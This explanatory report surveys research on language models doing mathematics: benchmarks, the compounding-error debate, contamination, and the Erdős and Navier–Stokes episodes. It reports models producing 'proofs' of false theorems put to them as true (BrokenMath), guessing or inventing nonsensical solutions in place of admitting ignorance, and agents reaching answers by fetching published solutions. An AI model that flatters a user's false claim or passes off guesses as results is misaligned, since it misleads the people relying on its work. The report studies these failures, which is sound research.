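This test cannot produce a score for comparing models, because Epoch AI removes each problem once someone solves it. Some problems may be impossible, since nobody knows whether the object they ask for exists. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that between 10% and 40% are impossible. Most open problems call for a general proof instead of an object, so success on this test may not carry over to the rest of mathematics.

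### Looking up the answer and giving up early

Another way to test a model is to give it problems that were open until recently. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used 40 problems that people or AI systems had solved during 2026. It gave seven agents three hours per problem and accepted only Lean proofs. The agents included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 but not the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

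Without a search tool, the best agent, built on GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 7 of the 40 problems. Yao and colleagues then excluded problems that an OpenAI model had originally solved and problems whose solutions predated GPT-6.1 Sol's training cutoff. The agent had solved 4 of the remaining 15. Most of the agents' successes without the live web were on three problems that humans had settled with short constructions.

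With access to the live web, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 27 problems. Across all agents, 167 of the 181 successful attempts with web access had fetched a published solution. One Erdős problem had a public Lean proof from April. Agents failed in all 28 attempts at this problem without the live web, but succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts with web access. In all 11, the agent first opened the problem's page or its discussion thread. Anyone who reports that a model solved a recent problem therefore needs to say whether it could search the web.

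Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the OpenAI models also stopped early, ending most of their attempts within minutes. When the harness instead kept restarting them and telling them how much time remained, GPT-6.1 Sol went from two solved problems to seven and Sonnet 5.5 from none to four. Even with the restarts, most of Sonnet's attempts ended in repeated messages that it could make no progress.

Scientific American reported in June 2026 that a basic model given an unsolved problem tends to say that it is too hard or to invent a nonsensical solution. Developers counter this by having other models check the work and send it back. "You're making the AI persist," Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof told the magazine. A low success rate may therefore partly reflect how readily a model gives up, and developers can raise it by improving the system around the model without changing the model itself.

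### Questions with no answer

Mathematicians often start from a question that turns out to make no sense as stated, and a useful assistant would notice this. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do, using 99 questions rejected from its benchmark because they contradicted themselves, lacked a necessary assumption or had no unique answer. A model scored only if it identified the flaw, and got no credit for giving an answer or for declining without a mathematical reason.

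A well-posed question from the same project shows how easy it is to miss a flaw in a question. A polynomial f satisfies f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x and f(f(x)) = 25x + 30, and the solver must find f(1). The first condition alone implies that f(x) = 5x + 5, so the answer is 10, and the second condition is consistent with this. If a misprint changed the 30 to 31, no polynomial would satisfy both conditions, but a solver who used only the first would still answer 10 without noticing the contradiction.

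The researchers gave each of eleven models three attempts at every question. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average over three attempts | Correct at least once in three |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 5.1% |

No model averaged above 50% on the flawed questions. Several found the flaw in more than half of them at least once, so their failures were partly due to inconsistency. GLM-5 scored highest on these questions but was among the weaker models on the benchmark's hard but valid ones. More computing did not reliably help. With more reasoning and a larger budget, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 18.5% to 29.7% on the hard valid questions but fell from 60.6% to 55.6% on the flawed ones, counting questions it solved at least once in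 three attempts.

All these models date from 2025 or early 2026. Later ones may do better, especially if asked to look for mistakes. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 helped Epoch AI find the faulty questions in FrontierMath.

### Proofs of false theorems

A model may also agree with a false statement because a user presents it as true, which researchers call sycophancy. *BrokenMath* (2025) measures this by asking models to prove false theorems. A language model made the theorems by changing problems from mathematics competitions into plausible but demonstrably false statements. For example, the olympiad problem about Pascal's triangle, in which every even k works, could become a request to prove that only multiples of 4 work. INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute that developed the test with ETH Zurich, says in its announcement that the test has 504 theorems and that experts verified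 them.

Another language model then judged whether the model under test had noticed the error or supplied a "proof". GPT-5, released in August 2025, did best, but it still accepted the false theorem 29% of the time. It solved 58% of the original problems. Better prompts and further training made the models they were tried on accept false theorems less often, but did not eliminate the problem.

Models were more likely to accept a false theorem when the original problem was hard for them, according to *Are you the asshole?*, an article about the research. This is more dangerous because users are most likely to want help with hard problems and least able to check the results. Models were also more likely to "prove" false theorems they had invented themselves, so a researcher who has the same model propose conjectures and then prove them needs an independent check.

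These figures are more than a year old. The best average score on MathArena's three research tests, one of which covers false claims, has risen steeply since GPT-5. Models have probably also become better at rejecting false claims, but an average over three tests cannot show by how much.

### Guessing

Strong models differ in how often they guess when they do not know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, which covers general knowledge as well as technical subjects and so is only indirect evidence about mathematics. The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it did not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October the rate was 50% for Claude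 Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A high rate does not always mean many wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and six wrongly, and declines the other four. Its rate is six out of ten, or 60%. Another model answers only 20 correctly and eight wrongly, and declines the other 72. Its rate is eight out of 80, or 10%, even though it gives more wrong answers. The first model is still harder to use in one respect, because its user gets little warning when it cannot answer correctly.

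Most mathematics benchmarks encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. First Proof's third batch instead deducted marks for wrong proofs, and Anthropic's system then left half the problems blank. Models may also be able to identify which of their answers are guesses, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on MathArena's August questions.

### Differences between fields

Models do better in some branches of mathematics than in others. Son and colleagues sorted their questions by subject and averaged the accuracy of 18 models. The averages ranged from 69.8% on infinite series to 14.6% on rings and algebras, with 57.8% on number theory, 31.2% on combinatorics and 24.7% on convex and discrete geometry. Part of this gap must come from the questions, since nobody can make a question on rings exactly as hard as one on series, and the set had only 24 questions on rings.

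On the same questions in convex and discrete geometry, the best model scored 57.8% and the worst scored zero. Gemini 3 Pro led in number theory and combinatorics, while Grok 4.1 Fast led in probability and geometry. A mathematician who chooses a model by its overall score could therefore pick the wrong one for a particular field.

For open problems, the pattern is harder to see because much of the evidence comes from a few lists. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians are studying what makes the Erdős problems unusual to judge how AI might affect other areas. Bloom's 68 problems lean towards Erdős's favourite subjects and Bloom's own, and seven of them concern a single kind of number set. Yao and colleagues collected 110 problems that people or AI systems solved in 2026. Group theory and number theory were the most common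 fields, with 19 problems each, but 40 of the 110 came from the Erdős list and 16 from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of group theory problems. AI companies have fewer ready-made questions to try in fields without such lists.

Tests that require Lean also leave out questions whose basic definitions are not in Mathlib. Only 16% of the more than 12,000 problem records that Yao and colleagues gathered had a Lean statement.

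SOOHAK's question writers found it much easier to write problems that the best models couldn't solve when the relevant mathematics was scattered across specialised papers, behind paywalls, or absent from accessible papers. They suggested this as one reason why some topics remain difficult for models.

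## The argument that errors multiply with every step

In slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called autoregressive language models "doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and bases each choice on the text so far, including its own output. LeCun assumed that each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. Training can make e smaller but never zero, so in LeCun's view only a different kind of model could solve the problem. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

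If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, the formula gives a 500-token answer only a 0.7% chance of being right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at that error rate, and about every 700 at 0.1%. Many proofs are longer than 700 tokens, and reasoning models write much more text before they answer. These models also write one token at a time, yet they have proved hard theorems, so the formula's premises cannot all hold for them.

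### Three premises

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on three premises Miranda lists: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong overall, but makes all its errors in one derivation out of ten, on a topic it knows poorly, where it gets 10% of the steps wrong. The other nine derivations are then flawless, even though the average error rate is still 1%.

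Tokens also differ in their risk of error. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov and Dong (2025) argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and that the reliability of a long text depends on those few tokens. If only 25 of an answer's 500 tokens carried any risk, at 1% each, the whole answer would be right 78% of the time. But in *LongProc* (2025), a test of long step-by-step outputs, most models made more errors per entry as the outputs got longer, so they did worse than a constant error rate would predict.

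The argument depends most on the premise that models never recover from an error. A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explained why this seemed plausible, using the example of a model that plays chess and may write that the queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books do not contain this kind of mistake, so a model trained to imitate them has been trained on hardly any corrections of it, and continues as if the queen were gone. Examples of models' mistakes with corrections would help, but the commenter thought that the dataset would have to be many times larger than the internet. Another replied that models could already reach a wrong answer, revise it in writing and end with a right one, so the chance of error could fall as well as rise.

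### Multiplication in *Faith and Fate*

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave the argument experimental support in *Faith and Fate*. They tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. All three require many small, easy steps. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4% with two four-digit numbers, according to Quanta Magazine.

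The drop from 59% to 4% is too steep to come from a constant error rate per step. Long multiplication takes 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 16 for two four-digit numbers. If the number of steps grows in the same proportion, an error rate that gives 59% accuracy on the smaller problem gives 0.59^(16/9), or about 39%, on the larger one. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) likewise concludes that no single error rate can produce both results.

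More training did not solve the problem. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on numbers of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions had the same result. The team then continued both kinds of training far beyond the usual point, at a cost of $90,000, without any improvement on the larger numbers.

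They attributed this to the model matching partial calculations it had seen in training. To calculate 7 × 49, for example, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. The team broke problems into such steps and counted how often each appeared in full in the training data. Steps from problems the model got right had appeared much more often than those from problems it got wrong. The model had also learned shortcuts, such as using only the last digits of two numbers to find the last digit of their product.

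The frequencies alone are weak evidence, because a student who knows the method also makes fewer mistakes on steps practised often. Another finding is harder to reconcile with rule-following. Of the model's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a combination missing from its training, 82.3% had at least one error in the working.

Later models may be less dependent on fragments. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examined multiplication errors by Qwen2.5 models. The larger the model, the more often its answer was off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, as happens when people make a mistake in long multiplication. The smaller models' accuracy depended more on whether a problem had appeared in the training text.

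Dziri and colleagues generalised LeCun's formula to allow for recovery from errors. Suppose a right intermediate result leads to a wrong one with probability ε, and a wrong one leads back to a right one with probability c. After many steps, the chance of being right approaches c/(c + ε). The team assumed that c is much smaller than ε, because the model could recover only by luck. If ε is 1%, the chance of being right falls to about 1% when c is 0.01%, but never below 98% when c is 50%. A long chain therefore need not fail if the model can recognise and repair its mistakes, even if it still makes some.

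### The effect of catching mistakes

Return to the chain of 500 steps with an error rate of 1%. If the model catches 99% of its wrong steps and redoes them, only about one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and the whole chain is right about 95% of the time. The benefit depends heavily on how many mistakes the model catches:

| Share of wrong steps caught and redone | Chance that all 500 steps are right |
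|---|---|
| none | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% |

These figures assume that the model has the same chance of catching every mistake. But a model that recalls a theorem incorrectly may miss the same error every time it checks. With an outside check such as Lean, even the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof could all be right.

Dividing the work also helps. Suppose the 500 steps are split into ten lemmas of 50 steps, and each lemma can be checked when it is finished. Each lemma is correct 60.5% of the time, so it takes about 1.65 attempts on average, and the whole job takes about 830 steps. If the work can be checked only at the end, the model needs about 152 attempts at the full chain on average, or 76,000 steps. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically, that reliability decays exponentially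 along one unbroken chain but resets between shorter segments keep errors from building up.

Parallel attempts give a model several chances to avoid an error. Even when nobody can check the answers, choosing the most common one can help if wrong attempts tend to disagree with one another, as it did for o1 on the AIME. Code tools reduce the number of steps the model itself must get right, because a computer can carry out a million steps exactly once the model has written a correct program.

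Some newer versions of the argument still do not allow for recovery from errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of error in which adding more text never brings an output closer to the correct one. That is reasonable for a text in which every word must be right, but it does not fit a chain of thought, where a model can write a wrong line, reject it and still give the right answer.

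### How reasoning models are trained

Developers made recovery more common by changing the training and keeping the token-by-token writing. They give the model many problems whose final answers a program can check. In a common form of this reinforcement learning, each problem goes through three steps:

1. The model writes several chains of thought, each ending in an answer. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random from the likely ones.
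2. A program compares each answer with the correct one and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software adjusts the network so that the text of attempts with above-average rewards becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Nobody has to mark the steps in between or show the model a worked solution.

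An attempt earns the full reward if the model corrects its mistake, but usually earns nothing if the mistake remains. The training therefore favours checking and backtracking. For example, a model might calculate 17 × 24 as 340 + 58 = 398. It can detect the error because 24 is a multiple of 3 and 398 is not, then recalculate 17 × 4 as 68 and correct the total to 408. The model thus generates the examples of its own mistakes and corrections that the commenter on chess thought nobody could collect. The training does less for proofs, because a right answer reached by faulty reasoning earns the same reward.

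*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows how large the effect can be in multiplication. The researchers first trained models on problems of which only a minority, such as 10% or 25%, came with worked steps. The models' most likely response was a guess without steps, which scored close to 0%. Occasionally, though, they wrote out the steps and got the right answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded those attempts, and accuracy rose to about 100%. It would have had almost nothing to reward in a model that only guessed, because such a model would multiply two four-digit numbers correctly about once in 100 million tries.

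OpenAI's models improved on the same task. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), found that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while o1 struggled with numbers longer than nine digits.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested LeCun's premises most directly, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

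The researchers then put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made, including the larger models. Errors were therefore not independent, and their rate was not constant, so LeCun's formula was too optimistic in this respect. Reasoning versions of Qwen3, by contrast, were as accurate after a record full of errors as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that the models may have avoided the problem by working out each turn afresh without consulting their earlier answers.

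Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. They point out that, by the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.9%, makes tasks ten times as long possible.

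### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, too, break down on long problems. They tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

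In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the researchers gave a model the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that it only had to carry out the steps, it failed at about the same size.

The study drew three main objections from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus:

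- Models sometimes stopped because of the length of the answer. One wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
- Some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, yet models lost marks for failing.
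- Models could describe the solution compactly. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for a reliable success rate.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the inclusion of unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited that puzzle to five pairs and dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that most failures had occurred well within the output limit. With 8 disks, models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves. Lawsen's own estimate supports this reply, since 64,000 tokens are enough for the moves with 12 or 13 disks, and most models had failed before 9. Shojaee and colleagues also defended the ban on programs, because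 they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

The collapse does not follow LeCun's formula closely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, it failed with only three pairs, making its first mistake after about four moves of an 11-move solution. Multiplying errors can hardly explain such an early failure. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

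The researchers also found direct evidence that models can recover from errors. On puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one later in its chain of thought. On the hardest ones, it often stuck to an early wrong solution until it ran out of tokens. So the models of early 2025 could correct themselves when a problem wasn't too hard, but they were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand. This is weak evidence about how well models can do mathematics, where a short argument often replaces a long list of cases. A month after the paper appeared, models reached gold-medal scores at the IMO.

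### Calculating without written steps

Models still do badly when they have to calculate without writing much down. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares leading models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, and counts an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits are right.

| Model | Multiplication, lowest setting | Multiplication, highest setting | Division, lowest setting | Division, highest setting |
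|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 6.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 15.6% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 16.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 48.0% |

GPT-5 ranked last at both tasks on the lowest reasoning setting, although it was by far the best when it could reason at length. Even at the highest setting, it calculated a standard deviation correctly only 34.4% of the time. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without written reasoning.

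The size of the numbers also matters. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measure the difficulty of a multiplication as the total number of digits in both factors times the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy was often close to zero for scores above 100, the score for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models read the numbers almost perfectly in text, images and sound, so the main difficulty was the calculation itself.

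*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) uses very small networks to show why multiplication is hard to learn from answers alone. The fourth digit from the right in a product of two four-digit numbers depends on four products of single digits, plus a carry that depends on six more. A network trained only on questions and answers learned the digits at both ends of the product but never learned most of the middle ones. It got less than 1% of the products entirely right, and a network with six times as many layers did no better.

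The team then trained a network of the original size on worked solutions, gradually removing the steps until only the question and answer remained. This network multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy without writing anything down. It had learned to store the products of single digits internally and retrieve them as needed. The team trained another network to keep track of a running sum internally, and it also reached perfect accuracy, without seeing a worked solution. Networks of this kind can therefore do at least this much multiplication without written steps, but ordinary training on answers does not teach them how.

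## The argument that models only reproduce their training data

In *Faith and Fate*, GPT-3 multiplied well only when the numbers were about as long as those in its training examples. Critics have drawn the broader conclusion from such results that a language model reproduces what its training text contains, so a right answer shows only that somebody had already written something close to it. "Something close" may mean the same problem, a similar problem, or just the methods a solution needs.

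Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying all the primes on a finite list and adding 1, which gives a number with a prime factor that is not on the list. This proof appears many times in any language model's training data.

A small change to Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Given any list of such primes, the new proof multiplies them together, multiplies the result by 4, and subtracts 1. For 3 and 7, this gives 4 × 21 − 1 = 83. The final number always leaves a remainder of 3, so at least one of its prime factors does too, and that factor cannot be on the list. A model that had seen only Euclid's proof could produce this one by imitating it.

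In 1737 Leonhard Euler proved Euclid's theorem in a very different way. He showed that if there were only finitely many primes, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … would be finite, which mathematicians already knew was false. Both ingredients were old, but combining them opened a new branch of number theory.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model has seen this problem | It solves a problem whose solution was neither in its training data nor within reach of its search tools |
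| The model has seen a similar problem | It does equally well when someone changes the rules or the numbers, or it solves a problem that specialists cannot match to earlier examples |
| The model can only combine known methods | It finds a method that specialists cannot trace to earlier work |

Euler's proof would arguably not refute the last claim, which could therefore be true of a system that does important mathematics.

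### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested for imitation by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks while keeping the method the same. One task was to add two-digit numbers in other bases. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, so one carries at nine instead of ten. For example, to add 47 and 38, one adds 7 and 8 to get one nine plus six, writes 6 and carries 1. The answer is 86, whereas in base 10 it would be 85.

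GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models they tested. To check that it understood the rule, they also asked it which number comes next in the given base. In base 9, for instance, 40 comes after 38.

| Base | Sums correct | Sums correct when asked to go step by step | Next number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91% |
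| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90% |

Misunderstanding the rule can explain only a small part of the drop. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but which programmers use far less often. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness to base 10. Changing a rule also hurt GPT-4's performance on computer code. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of a set of Python programs, but only 24.8% when the language numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0.

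These results do not show that GPT-4 could only recite. Its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. It also added four-digit numbers in base 10 correctly 83.4% of the time, and the 81 million possible pairs are too many for it to have memorised each sum. Wu and colleagues found that models which did better under the usual rules generally did better under the new ones too, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also acknowledged that addition in base 9 may be slightly harder in itself, and that people might need extra time for it.

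### Common and rare answers

Language models first learn to predict text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore expected them to do better when the task, the answer or the input is common in that text, even when the task has only one right answer. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

For example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

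Another task was to decode a sentence in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced the fluent but wrong answer "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

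On the same task, GPT-4 was much more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

GPT-4's 53% accuracy on very improbable strings of words is also evidence against the literal claim that models only reproduce their training data. Those strings almost certainly appear nowhere in the training text, so GPT-4 could not have copied them. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated a bias towards common text, which makes a model less reliable on unusual problems but does not prevent it from solving them.

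Reinforcement learning might weaken this bias, because it rewards correct answers even when their wording is unlikely. McCoy's team repeated some of the tests on o1 in 2024, in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* The model did much better than its predecessors on rare tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate on common tasks and answers than on rare ones, and used fewer tokens for them.

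### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) applied the same idea to primary-school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the originals, but the strongest models' scores fell only slightly.

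Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65 percentage points. Even o1-preview fell from about 95% to 77%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185.

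Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. That is a plausible explanation for the mistake with the kiwis, because school problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need. But a pupil in the habit of using every number might make the same mistake and still be able to reason.

Later reasoning models have done well on tasks whose answers nobody could have written down beforehand. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could keep a running total of more than 2,000 arbitrary numbers. But familiar problems can still mislead these models. The false theorems in BrokenMath are altered competition problems, and GPT-5 still "proved" 29% of them. Some of those failures may come from a tendency to agree with the user rather than from familiarity with the original problems.

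### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

The best-known case of a model returning existing work began with a literature search. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing Bloom's list in October 2025 and noticed that Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

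Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Many readers took this to mean that the model had proved ten new theorems. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature, but argued that this was valuable because the literature is hard to search.

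All ten problems in the announcement already had published solutions, and the model added no mathematics to them, so none counts as an example of a model solving an open problem.

The search for existing solutions to Erdős problems succeeded. A paper can settle an Erdős problem using different terminology and without mentioning Erdős, so a search for the obvious words will miss it. Google's Gemini, for example, found that problem 1089 had been solved unknowingly in a passing remark in a 1981 paper. Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT finds connections that Google Scholar cannot, because Google Scholar does not search by meaning. A mathematician can also check a reference by reading the paper, which is usually easier than checking a new proof that nobody has refereed.

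By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems listed as solved, according to Scientific American. Most of this help was literature search. In many other cases models had combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician, and in at least two a model had produced an original proof with little human help. Anyone counting the solved problems would have to separate these cases. A proof checker cannot separate them because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the result is new.

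### Problems with no published solution

To rule out contamination, a tester needs a problem whose solution the model cannot have read. Unpublished results are one option, and First Proof took its lemmas from them, but even the mathematicians who proved them can overlook a leak. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer contributed one problem to the first batch without remembering that his website had once included a partial proof, which the Internet Archive had saved.

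An open problem is a safer test because, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, the literature contains no complete solution to reproduce. Someone still has to search the literature carefully, or the October episode could happen again. Specialists are very unlikely to have all missed a published solution to a famous problem. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture had no earlier disproof to recall.

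It is therefore no longer reasonable to claim that models can solve only problems they have already seen. A particular score may still partly reflect answers reproduced from the training data, especially on an old test whose questions and answers are widely available online.

Solving an open problem is weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen something similar. The problem may have stayed open because nobody had tried a routine argument on it, in which case a model could solve it by imitating the proof of a related theorem. Bloom thinks this happened with many of the Erdős problems that AI solved, which mathematicians had forgotten until his website drew attention to them.

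Bloom makes three exceptions: the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183, both about networks. All three were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had written many papers and proved partial results about them. He regards their solution as a turning point in AI's ability to do meaningful research. If a routine modification had been enough, one of the many specialists who worked on these problems would probably have found it.

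### Whether the methods are new

Years of failed attempts by specialists do not prove that a problem needs a new method. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may yield to a small change that everyone had missed. Solutions often rearrange existing ideas, and experts may need a long time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea or repackages older work. The unit distance disproof combines known methods, as Euler's proof did, and applies them to a new question.

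It can be hard to say where a method came from, as the Navier–Stokes problem shows. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid flow under a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing such breakdowns by hand for simpler equations. They start with a suitable flow and add infinitely many disturbances, each on a smaller scale than the last.

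The European Mathematical Society said that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to this programme. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, also believes the model followed the programme. Alpöge thought the proof looked more like another strategy that he and Buckmaster had. On either account, the model carried out a strategy that people had begun and took it further than they had.

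In August 2026 Timothy Gowers observed that models had succeeded mostly with counterexamples. He attributed this to their wide knowledge and their ability to try many approaches that a person would think unlikely to work. He suggested looking instead for proofs whose methods are surprising at first but seem natural in hindsight. OpenAI's October release made his observation out of date, since most of its results were general proofs. The release did not settle whether models meet his stricter standard, because a general proof may use only familiar methods.

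### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that would remove human methods from the comparison. He named it the AlphaZero Test after the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In Sarnak's description, quoted by Gamburd, a theorem-proving machine would get no outside data or theory. It would be given the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it and have to decide whether it is true.

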